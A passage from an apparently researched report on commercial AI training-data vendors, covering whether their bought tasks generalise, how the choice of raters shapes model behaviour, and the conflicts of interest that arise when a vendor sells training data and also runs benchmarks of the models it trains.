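| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for a different shop | Surge | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| BFCL Parallel | Calls several software functions at once | Surge | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple | Calls one software function | Surge | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| GDPval | Professional work in 44 occupations | Mercor | 55.0% | 62.7% |
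| APEX | Professional cases without tools | Mercor | 52.5% | 58.2% |

Toolathlon is the most convincing of these. Its tasks, such as managing servers or marking students' assignments, have little to do with computer parts or corporate law, and it checks the result in the software instead of using a language model as the judge. Both vendors' models improved on it by similar amounts. Surge's model also became more dependable, completing 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10. The GDPval figure is less certain because Robinson ran that test only once.

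Within APEX, Robinson improved most in medicine and law, even though its training had included no medicine. It did slightly worse in finance, which it had trained on, but that difference could be due to chance. These results would be surprising if a model learned mainly the subjects it trained on.

Robinson attributes the medical gains to better working habits. In one case, GLM-4.7 and the trained model both chose the right categories of tests, but GLM-4.7 left out some of the veins to scan and recommended a colonoscopy without mentioning biopsies. The trained model included these details. It may have improved without learning any medicine, either because it had better working habits or because it had learned to write more, which helps on any test that awards points for each item mentioned.

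Scores on knowledge tests fit this explanation. After Mercor's training, neither GLM-4.7's nor the Qwen models' scores changed significantly on Humanity's Last Exam or on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Practising legal and financial tasks apparently taught the models skills that are useful almost anywhere, namely searching files, checking figures and finishing the job, but few new facts about unrelated subjects.

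Mercor also tested whether the gains depended on the particular software. It retested its Qwen models in a very different harness, where they had to write code instead of using ready-made tools, and most of the improvement remained. The models also got better at Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The smaller model carried over more of its gains, probably because it had come to rely on code during training.

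Research from outside the data business gives a mixed picture. Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and ByteDance, say in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* that RL on narrow tasks generalises poorly and leaves models brittle when they are given new tools. They propose training on a wide variety of synthetic environments made from code. ToolRL, a 2025 study that Mehta and colleagues cite, found that models trained with RL coped better with unfamiliar tools than models trained on example answers. Variety in the training tasks may therefore matter more than the profession they come from. That would help vendors with broad catalogues, but also labs that can generate varied tasks automatically.

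Foody and Kang could still be right about the last part of learning a job. A model can carry good habits over to tax law and still apply the wrong rule for a particular year or present the answer in a way an accountant wouldn't. In Mercor's example of a corporate tax problem, the trained model spent nine steps reading the tax code before it checked the payments. It could read the code because somebody had put it in the model's files. Training on other kinds of work probably won't teach a model rules that nobody has written down.

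### Better base models, more computing and better algorithms

Bought data is only one reason that models have improved. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The speedup roughly coincides with the rise of RL and reasoning models. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, and suggests that large-scale RL may have caused both changes.

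Anthropic's leaders were discussing large purchases of RL environments in September 2025, but the company would have made most of them after its models had already started improving faster. The dates are therefore weak evidence that the vendors' data caused the speed-up. Large-scale RL also needs computing power, suitable algorithms and engineers, and the timing can't separate their effects from the effect of the data.

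Base models have also been improving much faster since early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. The models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Vendors probably had little to do with this, because they sell mostly post-training data. They may have had some influence, since labs sometimes add successful attempts from RL environments to the later part of pre-training, and OpenAI measured its models on its own code.

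A better base model doesn't guarantee a more capable product. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index, at 137. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that labs pace AI development with limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A developer could obey a limit on loss alone and still make its model much more capable through RL.

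Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and often far fewer. Outsiders had generally assumed more. If Anthropic did use less computing, other factors must explain more of the improvement, and better data could be one of them.

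### Does "algorithmic progress" include better data?

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include gains from better data, because researchers tend to measure that progress as whatever improvement computing power doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the research behind its Capabilities Index, says that developers need about one-sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability. A model that took 6 × 10²⁵ calculations one year would take 10²⁵ the next. The researchers compared models' capabilities with estimates of their training compute and attributed the remaining improvement to "better software".

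The method has no separate category for data. Suppose a lab trains two models with the same amount of computing, gives only the second one 50,000 tasks from a vendor, and the second scores higher. The method would count this as a gain in software efficiency and leave out the tens of millions of dollars the lab might have paid for the tasks.

Other estimates differ in whether they count post-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, puts algorithmic progress between 2023 and 2025 at 16- to 60-fold a year. That figure includes post-training, and so includes the effect of vendors' data. An older estimate of threefold a year, which MIRI also cites, covers only pre-training and so leaves out most of what vendors sell. The two estimates also cover different years and use different methods, so data can't account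 for the whole gap.

*My picture of the present in AI* gives one writer's rough guess that algorithms account for around 60% to 80% of progress, with more computing and more spending on data as additional causes. Data and computing would then share the other 20% to 40%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* traces some earlier progress to specific inventions, such as the switch in 2017 and 2018 to the transformer, the design that today's language models use. Nobody has published a breakdown for the commercial models of the past two years that gives bought data its own share.

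Kaplan's claim has the same ambiguity. Kaplan contrasts algorithms with computing, and better data could count as algorithmic progress. A data vendor could therefore agree with Kaplan and still claim part of the credit.

### Data that labs don't have to buy

Even if better data has made a large difference, it didn't necessarily come from vendors, because labs can generate tasks with their own models. Microsoft's *Echoverse* describes twelve simulated worlds for training models to use computers. Ten cover whole fields of work, and two each drill a single skill, such as picking dates from a calendar. A model generates each world, another training run exposes weaknesses, and Microsoft's system uses the results to improve both the world and the model. Microsoft built these environments itself, though it agrees with Surge that detailed environments work better than a large number of shallow ones.

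Users are another source of data. Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, has said that its users produce the kind of data labs pay for, and OpenAI and xAI were interested in buying the data, according to The Information. These records come from people doing their own work, whereas a contractor who invents a programming problem has to guess what such people need. But a record of someone's work doesn't include a rubric for grading it, and many lawyers and hospitals would refuse to share their records.

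Nobody has published a direct comparison between a vendor's tasks and these alternatives. Mehta and colleagues planned to compare CoreCraft with versions that had synthetic tasks or simpler rubrics, but left this to future work. There is good evidence that Surge's tasks can improve a model, but no evidence yet that the model needed tasks written by experts.

### Isolating one vendor's contribution

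Public results can't show how much of a model's improvement comes from bought data, and APEX-Agents is an example. In January 2026 the best model passed 24.0% of its tasks, and the two open models that Vidgen and colleagues tested passed fewer than 5%. Mercor later listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%. Mercor revised the benchmark in between, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the models have clearly improved a great deal. Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among Mercor's top customers. They may have bought thousands of similar tasks, or their models may have improved at office work for other reasons, or both.

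Open models have also improved at these tasks. Qwen3.5-397B passed 16.1% of them before Mercor trained it, at least 11 points more than any of the open models tested in January. Mercor's training then added 11 points. Choosing a newer model seems to have helped about as much as training on 1,928 expert tasks. However, part of the earlier difference comes from Mercor's repairs to the harness, and Qwen's developer may have bought data too.

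To isolate a vendor's contribution, a lab would have to train several copies of the same model with the same algorithm and computing, changing only the data. Then it would test them on tasks that the vendor had no part in writing. What it learned would depend on what the other copies received:

| The comparison copy gets | The difference shows |
|---|---|
| No extra training | Whether training on the vendor's tasks helps |
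| The same number of synthetic or in-house tasks | Whether the vendor's tasks are better than the lab's own |
| Whatever else the same money would buy | Whether the purchase was worthwhile |

Surge and Mercor have published only the comparison in the top row, which is most useful to a customer deciding whether the product works. The other two are better measures of a vendor's influence, because a lab that could get the same improvement elsewhere doesn't depend on the vendor.

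Even a well-designed experiment might miss a small effect. Mercor found that a model's score on 480 tasks can vary by one to three points from one run to the next. If a lab buys data from 25 vendors and one vendor's data raises the score by a single point, the lab would have to repeat the test many times to detect the gain.

How much bought data adds also depends on what else the lab has. Suppose a model scores 20%, and either new tasks or more computing alone would raise it to 22%, but the two together would raise it to 32%. If the lab adds the tasks first, they appear to contribute 2 points. If it adds them last, they appear to contribute 10. Both figures are correct, because computing helps more when the model has something worth practising. Barber and Denain similarly warn that labs without good tasks may waste much of their RL computing. Labs spend far more on computing than on environments,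 but that doesn't show that computing contributes more.

Outsiders can run some of these comparisons on open models. Mercor published its training program and trained models, and explained how to use the program with other tasks. A university could train a copy of Qwen on synthetic tasks and compare it with Mercor's trained version. This would take a lot of computing, though less with the smaller Qwen model. The result might not apply to the strongest models, which have probably already been trained on many similar tasks and so have less to gain from another 2,000.

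To measure the effect of bought data on those models, an outsider would need the unreleased base model, the list of datasets and enough computing power to repeat the training. Labs keep the first two secret, and vendors often don't know how labs use their products. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power, but not what data it buys.

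Even invited investigators can publish only part of what they learn. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a description that would fit a list of the datasets that had improved Claude the most.

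## Which abilities and whose standards does the market favour?

The market favours work that businesses pay a lot for and that a grader can easily check. Vendors say demand is highest for software engineering, followed by finance and consulting. They say law is also popular but harder to score. The standards come partly from labs' instructions and partly from the people vendors recruit to write criteria and rate answers. Experiments suggest that recruiting different people can change a model's tone, though the measured effects are small.

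### Valuable work that is easy to check

One startup founder told Barber and Denain that labs focus heavily on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Vendors told The Verge nearly the same thing for *Feeding the machine*.

The market favours a subject only if its results can be checked and many businesses need it. Mathematics is very easy to check, and labs started with it and programming. By January 2026, however, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for maths "might be shrinking", while orders for office work were growing quickly. Filing an expense report, for example, meets both conditions because a great many businesses need it and a program can check the result.

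Advertising copy has plenty of paying customers but no objective test of quality. The same is true of financial analysis, according to the extracts in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. Finance is still near the top of vendors' lists, probably because graders can check many of the figures in an analysis against a correct answer.

Early results also encouraged labs to buy checkable work, since OpenAI's o1 had improved most in subjects with clear right answers, as SemiAnalysis reported.

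The rule also affects what models learn within a field. A researcher at a younger AI developer told Barber and Denain that many programs can pass the same tests, but some are better designed. A grader that only runs the tests can't reward better design. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the developer Cohere, told The Verge that RL copes poorly with "multiple conflicting values that need to coexist".

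Models have improved very quickly at accounting, which fits the rule well. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark, and they scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

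The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from bought data. The tasks were also well defined, which makes them easier to grade than an accountant's less orderly work, such as finding what a client has left out of the books.

### Why law is harder to score

Cai suggests judging how checkable a field is by asking whether its tasks break down into verifiable steps, whether people agree on what counts as correct, and how often real work supplies examples of checked answers. Law probably does well only on the first. A lawyer can review a contract clause by clause, but two good lawyers may disagree about whether a clause is too risky. Most legal advice is also confidential, and no court ever rules on much of it.

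The legal software company Harvey uses long rubrics to grade models on legal work. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* describes a task from Harvey's benchmark in which a model receives the documents for a fictional $458 million acquisition. The model has to find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risks and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues, and an attempt has to meet every criterion to pass.

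This makes passes rare. The model that Applied Compute trained for Harvey met 91.3% of criteria across the benchmark, but its pass rate across all tasks was 12.6%. If it had a 91.3% chance of meeting each of these 57 criteria, and its mistakes were independent, it would pass about 0.6% of its attempts (0.913⁵⁷). It would need a 98.8% chance on each criterion to pass half the time. The actual pass rate across all tasks was higher than 0.6%, probably because mistakes cluster in the same attempts and some tasks have fewer criteria.

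Practising attorneys wrote the rubrics to include what a supervising partner or client would check before the work went out. That standard makes sense for a large acquisition, but a tenant facing eviction might care more about whether the advice is short and easy to follow.

### Mercor's map of the US economy

Public benchmarks give some idea of which jobs get attention. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with O*NET, a US government database of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. A language model read each benchmark prompt and listed every O*NET task the prompt seemed to match. Mercor compared the model's choices with those of human experts, but only for its own benchmarks.

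Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks is. By this measure, the benchmarks cover 208 occupations (23%) but only 924 tasks (5%). The average covered occupation therefore has between four and five covered tasks, while the average occupation has about 20 tasks.

| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
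| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Community service | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Six of the 22 job families have no covered occupations. The high figure for community service doesn't obviously fit the rule about value and checkability, though it may partly reflect prompts that match tasks in several occupations.

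Mercor found that benchmarks are more likely to cover a task if employers spend more in total on wages for the occupation that does it. Benchmarks cover many of the lawyers' tasks that AI could help with, but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI. This supports the idea that market size, as well as how easily a model could do the work, affects which work gets tested.

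The five-prompt threshold can overstate or understate coverage. O*NET lists preparing wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts as a single task for lawyers, so five prompts about leases would be enough to count the whole task as covered. Another task with four excellent prompts would be counted as uncovered.

Mercor also chose which benchmarks to include. It wanted realistic tasks that a model carries out itself and required at least 25 public tasks from every benchmark except its own. It left out benchmarks that the best models had already mastered and limited how many it included for each job family, so the map understates how heavily benchmarks favour software. Any relevant benchmark missing from the list makes the rest of the economy look more neglected than it is.

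O*NET is incomplete too. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in the database. A map built on O*NET can't show whether benchmarks cover those tasks.

Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. The estimate relies on a language model's guesses about how long each task takes, and it includes physical work such as building and cooking. Mercor has an interest in a high number, because it sells tests and training data and says it hopes to help fill the gaps. Still, an academic project, *AI Agents for Human Work*, also found that benchmarks for AI agents focus on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields.

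Labs may have private training data for abilities that no public benchmark measures. Data companies have advertised for teachers, chefs, archivists, police sergeants and rental-counter clerks, according to beSpacific, and one wanted experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor". These advertisements suggest that labs buy some data far outside software and finance, but they don't show how much.

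### Paying for neglected fields

Vendors argue that they widen the range of things models can do, and they profit if labs believe this. In the talk published by Sequoia Capital, Foody said that environments have to spread to every category of the economy, and that in most fields only people can measure what the best models get wrong. Invisible Technologies, another vendor, says labs can build coding and maths environments themselves but can't hire enough specialists to cover healthcare, law and finance as well.

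With rubrics such as HealthBench's, labs can score work that no program could check. Without paid experts, labs might have concentrated even more on maths and code.

Rubrics don't create a market for the work, however. At $2,000 each, 1,000 tasks cost $2 million whether they train a model to help a million people or a few thousand, so labs still have a reason to buy tasks for large professions first. Smaller professions may benefit indirectly. For example, a model that Mercor trained on legal and financial work also improved at medical cases.

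### Who writes the criteria?

Vendors advertise their most distinguished experts but recruit generalists for some projects. Mercor's listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offered $50 to $60 an hour to people who would write research questions, answers and evaluation materials for a leading AI lab. Applicants needed a recent or unfinished master's degree, or a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution" and two or three years' experience. They also needed a Mac and had to talk to an AI interviewer for about three minutes. These requirements exclude many people who might judge an answer differently, such as those with plenty of experience but no degree.

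Some projects use very few judges. Mercor wanted 25 people for its *Business Domain Expert* project, to cover administration, marketing, human resources and accounting. Each would complete one task and then rank five models' attempts at it. With about six experts in each field, one person's taste could noticeably affect the results.

Workers describe both personal judgement and supervision. In an account excerpted by Longreads (2026), a screenwriter named Fowler recalls typing rubrics into an online spreadsheet and queueing on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. Fowler was hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. 科技迷M reports that Katya, the writer whose first Mercor project ended abruptly, later rated a chatbot's conversations with real users. Many seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam, and Katya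 had to judge whether the chatbot's tone suited them.

Shorter deadlines can lead workers to replace some of their own expertise with AI. A retail specialist whose job was to write requests that would make a model fail told the same reporter that Mercor had cut the time allowed for each task from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Eventually the specialist asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make the requests too hard for them, then had another chatbot make the text sound more human. Data companies forbid this because they are selling human expertise.

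Working conditions might also affect ratings through raters' moods. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that a rater's mood could influence which answers they prefer, and that models could learn the resulting pattern. This is a hypothesis, and according to the paper, the size of any effect on models is unknown.

### How the choice of raters changes a model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment, which trained the same models on different groups' ratings. The 1,095 participants, recruited in the United States and Germany, each rated five responses to prompts about gender for qualities such as toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. Women rated the responses as more toxic than men did, and conservative and Black participants rated them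 as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven small and medium-sized models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the responses people prefer. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher on the same measure than models trained on Black participants'.

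These scores came from another model, GPT-4o-mini. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its ratings of emotional awareness may match some groups' standards better than others'. The experiment therefore shows that the raters changed the models' behaviour, but not that one group's ratings produced objectively better models. People within each group also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44.

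Other research suggests that the choice of raters sometimes matters less. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose the better action in a range of everyday and social situations. Their preferences were similar across the demographic groups in the study, though most participants lived in the United States or Britain.

Some biases may also begin before anyone rates an answer. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' judgements about content moderation with those of different groups of people. The match was worst for the largest group, which had 169 members. Models from different developers showed almost the same pattern, so the paper suggests the bias may come from pre-training. If so, hiring more raters from that group wouldn't remove it.

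Flattery probably depends less on which group a vendor hires, because most people like to hear that they are right. Asking raters to check the facts before choosing an answer might help more than recruiting different raters. Outsiders can't easily study many other biases. According to *BA-DPO* (2026), any collection of ratings can reveal a preference for long or heavily formatted answers, but no known public collection both identifies the raters and contains responses marked by gender or race.

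### Why models overuse words such as "delve"

After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific abstracts. A popular explanation was that OpenAI's raters included many Nigerians, who supposedly use "delve" more often. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 such words but found no sign that they were especially common in any national variety of English. They also weren't common enough in likely training material, such as Wikipedia and news articles, to explain why ChatGPT uses them so often. An experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have become suspicious of "delve".

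The same researchers, Juzek and Ward, then ran a better test in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before post-training and one from after. In the models' continuations, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Post-training includes more than human feedback, but they considered feedback the most likely cause.

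To test that, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Participants chose between pairs of abstracts on the same subject and of similar length, one of which contained more of the words that Llama had started to overuse. After Juzek and Ward removed careless participants, people preferred the version with more of these words in 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices.

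This preference is slight, but training can amplify it. In the standard mathematical model of preference training, the effect on the relative likelihood of two texts is:

ratio after training = ratio before × (preference odds)^(1/β)

Here β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. The preference odds are 52.4 ÷ 47.6, or about 1.10. If β is 0.1, a common setting, training multiplies the model's odds of writing the preferred version by 1.10¹⁰, or about 2.6. A model that was equally likely to write either version would then write the one with more of these words 72% of the time. Real training is messier, but this shows how a preference too weak for any single rater to notice can become an obvious habit.

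The experiment didn't test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed abstracts containing the best-known AI words. It also had no comparison group from richer countries, so it can't show that the raters' location mattered. The raters may have been younger than most readers, or may have skimmed unfamiliar science and taken impressive words as a sign of quality. If skimming was the cause, a vendor could reduce the problem by giving raters more time or hiring people who know the subject.

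### What the lab decides and what the vendor decides

A lab's instructions can settle what raters judge and what scale they use. The vendor usually recruits the raters and checks their work, although a lab can set rules for that too. Ali and colleagues tested an example of each kind of choice, so their results allow a rough comparison of how much each one matters:

| Choice | Who usually decides | Further reduction in toxicity |
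|---|---|---|
| A five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no rating | Lab, through its instructions | 4.4 points |
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Vendor, through recruitment | 3.5 points |
| Every rating instead of the majority's view | Vendor, through quality checks | 8.4 points |

The middle column is an inference from how labs and vendors usually divide the work, because Ali and colleagues ran the whole process themselves. In their experiment, how they combined conflicting ratings mattered more than the raters' gender.

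Quality checks also determine whose opinions count. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of their 400 participants, most of them for failing attention checks. They had good reason to, but a vendor with looser or stricter checks would deliver different ratings from the same pool of people.

Mercor advises customers to test raters on "golden tasks", which have answers chosen in advance, and to have several people rate each response, using consensus to reduce individual bias. It says low agreement is a sign of unclear instructions. These methods work well when a question has a right answer. But physicians who graded HealthBench responses often disagreed for reasons other than unclear questions, and some disagreements about tone or offence reflect differences in values.

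Discarding those disagreements can make training less effective. When Ali and colleagues kept every rating, training reduced toxicity by 24.2 points. When they kept only the responses on which all raters agreed, it fell by 3.9 points. Part of the difference is that raters disagreed on 85% of the responses, so the second set was much smaller. But averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, compared with 15.8 for a majority vote, even though both methods leave one score per response. A vendor that delivers only the majority's answer therefore removes information the lab could have used, and the lab can recover it only by asking for the individual ratings.

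## Can a company that sells training data be trusted to test models?

It depends on who uses the results. A lab that buys a private test can read its model's failures and judge whether they are real. The public can't properly check a vendor's leaderboard if the questions and the vendor's contracts with the ranked labs are both secret. The main paper on this problem found no sign of favouritism in Scale AI's rankings, but its experiment suggests that a vendor could favour its customers without meaning to.

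### How the pressures differ by product

A vendor that sells both tests and training data benefits from finding faults in models, but if it depends on a lab's business, it may also avoid embarrassing that lab.

Private diagnostic tests, such as Scale Evaluation, mainly encourage a vendor to find faults, because the lab has paid to learn what its model does badly and can keep the results private. Inventing faults would be risky because the lab's staff can read the failed responses. A vendor could more easily bias the results by looking hardest for faults it can sell training data to fix. A vendor with thousands of lawyers available and few chemists has good reason to test legal research more thoroughly than chemistry.

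A data vendor that runs a public benchmark benefits when every model scores low, because low scores help it persuade developers that they need its data. It also benefits when its customers' models rank high. Both could happen on the same benchmark, for example if the best model scores only 25% and belongs to the vendor's largest customer.

Safety tests put the most pressure on a vendor to be lenient, because a bad result can delay a release or alarm a regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) loosely estimates that a basic outside audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024. A vendor that audited a customer of that size would risk losing annual revenue worth at least 250 times the audit fee.

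### An experiment with two imaginary vendors

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) examined private leaderboards run by companies that also sell training data. Its main example was Scale, which ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while listing both companies as customers. Maini worked for DatologyAI, which improves training data for AI developers, and so had a possible commercial interest in the subject.

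The most obvious worry is that a vendor could design a test around a paying customer's strengths. A vendor could also favour a customer without meaning to. Its test questions might resemble the training tasks it sold to that customer. The experts who grade the test might also have written the customer's training data, and would then tend to prefer answers written their way.

The experiment covers only this last possibility. Bansal and Maini used GPT-4o to play the experts at an imaginary vendor called Alpha, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play those at its competitor, Beta. Each model answered the same 10,000 requests. Bansal and Maini then trained one copy of a small Mistral model on Alpha's answers and another on Beta's. Both copies responded to 805 new requests, and GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better response in almost every pair.

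| Judge | Preferred the model trained by Alpha | Preferred the model trained by Beta |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Alpha) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Beta) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

They measured each judge's bias towards the model trained on its own answers:

self-bias = (own judge's votes for the model − other judge's votes for it) ÷ (both judges' votes for it)

For GPT-4o this is (407 − 314) ÷ (407 + 314), or 12.9%. For Claude it is (489 − 396) ÷ (489 + 396), or 10.5%. Bansal and Maini suggest that the two judges may evaluate differently, but the formula can't show that. Both judges compared the same 803 pairs, so both numerators are 93. The percentages differ only because Beta's model got more votes overall.

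The experiment therefore measures how much the judges disagree, but not which of them is biased. GPT-4o might be fair and Claude biased, or Beta's model might deserve about 55% of the votes, with each judge leaning about six percentage points towards its own. Either way, changing the judge moved each model by 44 points on Chatbot Arena's rating scale. That is about four times what a lab would gain there by privately testing 27 identical versions and publishing the best score.

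The effect is probably smaller for real vendors, because their human experts have varied tastes, while language models tend to recognise and prefer their own writing. Real labs also use many vendors, but each imaginary customer got all its extra training from one.

However, the experiment left out any advantage from training on similar questions. That advantage can be large. In Surge's CoreCraft experiment, such training was enough to move an open model past Claude Opus 4.5 on Surge's own test. Surge said which model had been trained this way because it wanted to show that the training worked. A leaderboard that showed the same result without that information would mislead its readers.

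### Scale's leaderboards and the vendors' defences

Scale Labs listed 19 leaderboards in October 2026. Meta, which bought 49% of Scale in 2025, had the top model on at least five of them. Its Muse models took the top three places in finance, law and crisis support, but none of the top three on the five software leaderboards.

Shared experts or similar training data could produce this pattern. It could also arise because Meta worked hardest on those subjects or because Scale didn't test every rival's newest model. To find out, a tester with no ties to either company would have to give the same models a similar test.

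Scale's main defences are keeping its questions private and listing a model only if its developer hasn't encountered them before. It isn't clear how strictly Scale applies this rule. The finance leaderboard has an older Muse model alongside two that Scale Labs marks as new, so Scale has apparently run the test on Meta's models more than once. Scale may have a way to stop Meta from keeping the questions, but it doesn't describe one in the published rule. The rule also can't prevent leaks inside Scale, where staff or contractors who know the test might write training tasks.

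A vendor can reduce that risk by separating its teams. Scale tests models through a research arm, which it launched as the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab (SEAL). Bansal and Maini recommend a stronger barrier, modelled on those that financial firms keep between divisions with conflicting interests. At a data vendor, it would have to cover contractors as well as employees. Scale's leaderboard rules don't describe such a barrier.

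Vendors can also argue that cheating would ruin their reputations. Forum AI, which sells evaluations, makes a version of this argument in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*. It uses well-known experts under their own names and says this makes "quiet capture" harder. That seems right for deliberate favouritism, which could end an expert's career. Naming experts would do less to prevent bias from taste, because an expert who honestly prefers a familiar style has nothing to hide. Concern for reputation also helps only if somebody can discover the problem. Accounting firms had reputations to protect too, and Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard scandals as evidence that auditors also need rules on independence.

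### Public questions or private ones?

Secrecy helps keep test questions out of training data, but outsiders then have to trust the tester. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise in which a benchmark's content stays private but its design is published. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

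Truong and colleagues base their case for secrecy partly on economics. If a lab knows that law counts for 80% of the score on a benchmark covering law and medicine, it will work mostly on law. If it knows only that one of the two subjects counts for 80%, it has reason to work on both. Truong and colleagues cite a 2018 model in which Ederer and colleagues showed that hiding the scoring weights can work better than any scheme that discloses them, provided that the lab dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the tester does.

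Secrecy can also backfire. In other models that Truong and colleagues review, people who share information can work out a hidden rule, which gives them an advantage over those who can't. A vendor's customers could have a similar advantage over other labs. If they have bought thousands of tasks from the people who wrote the test, they may have a good idea of what it rewards.

The SAT, the American college admissions test, is the closest match to the compromise. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The table shows how open Truong and colleagues consider several tests to be.

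| Test | Run by | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | College Board | Private | Public |
| Face recognition tests | NIST, a US government agency | Mostly private | Partly public |
| HELM, a set of language model tests | Stanford University | Public | Public |
| SEAL leaderboards | Scale AI | Private | Mostly private |

AI tests are harder to protect than the SAT because an AI company can keep every question that a tester sends to its model, while a student may remember only a few. Truong and colleagues therefore want testers to replace their questions regularly. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Canada's AI safety institute favours publishing as much as possible while withholding details that could contaminate a test or help someone misuse a model.

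Publishing the design of a legal benchmark would help outsiders judge whether it covers the right kind of law, but they still couldn't tell whether the private questions resemble tasks the vendor has sold to one of the labs. To check that, someone independent would have to compare the questions with the tasks the vendor has sold.

### FrontierMath

Conflicts of interest also affect non-profits. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a private benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, whereas no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

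Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems, and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside as a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

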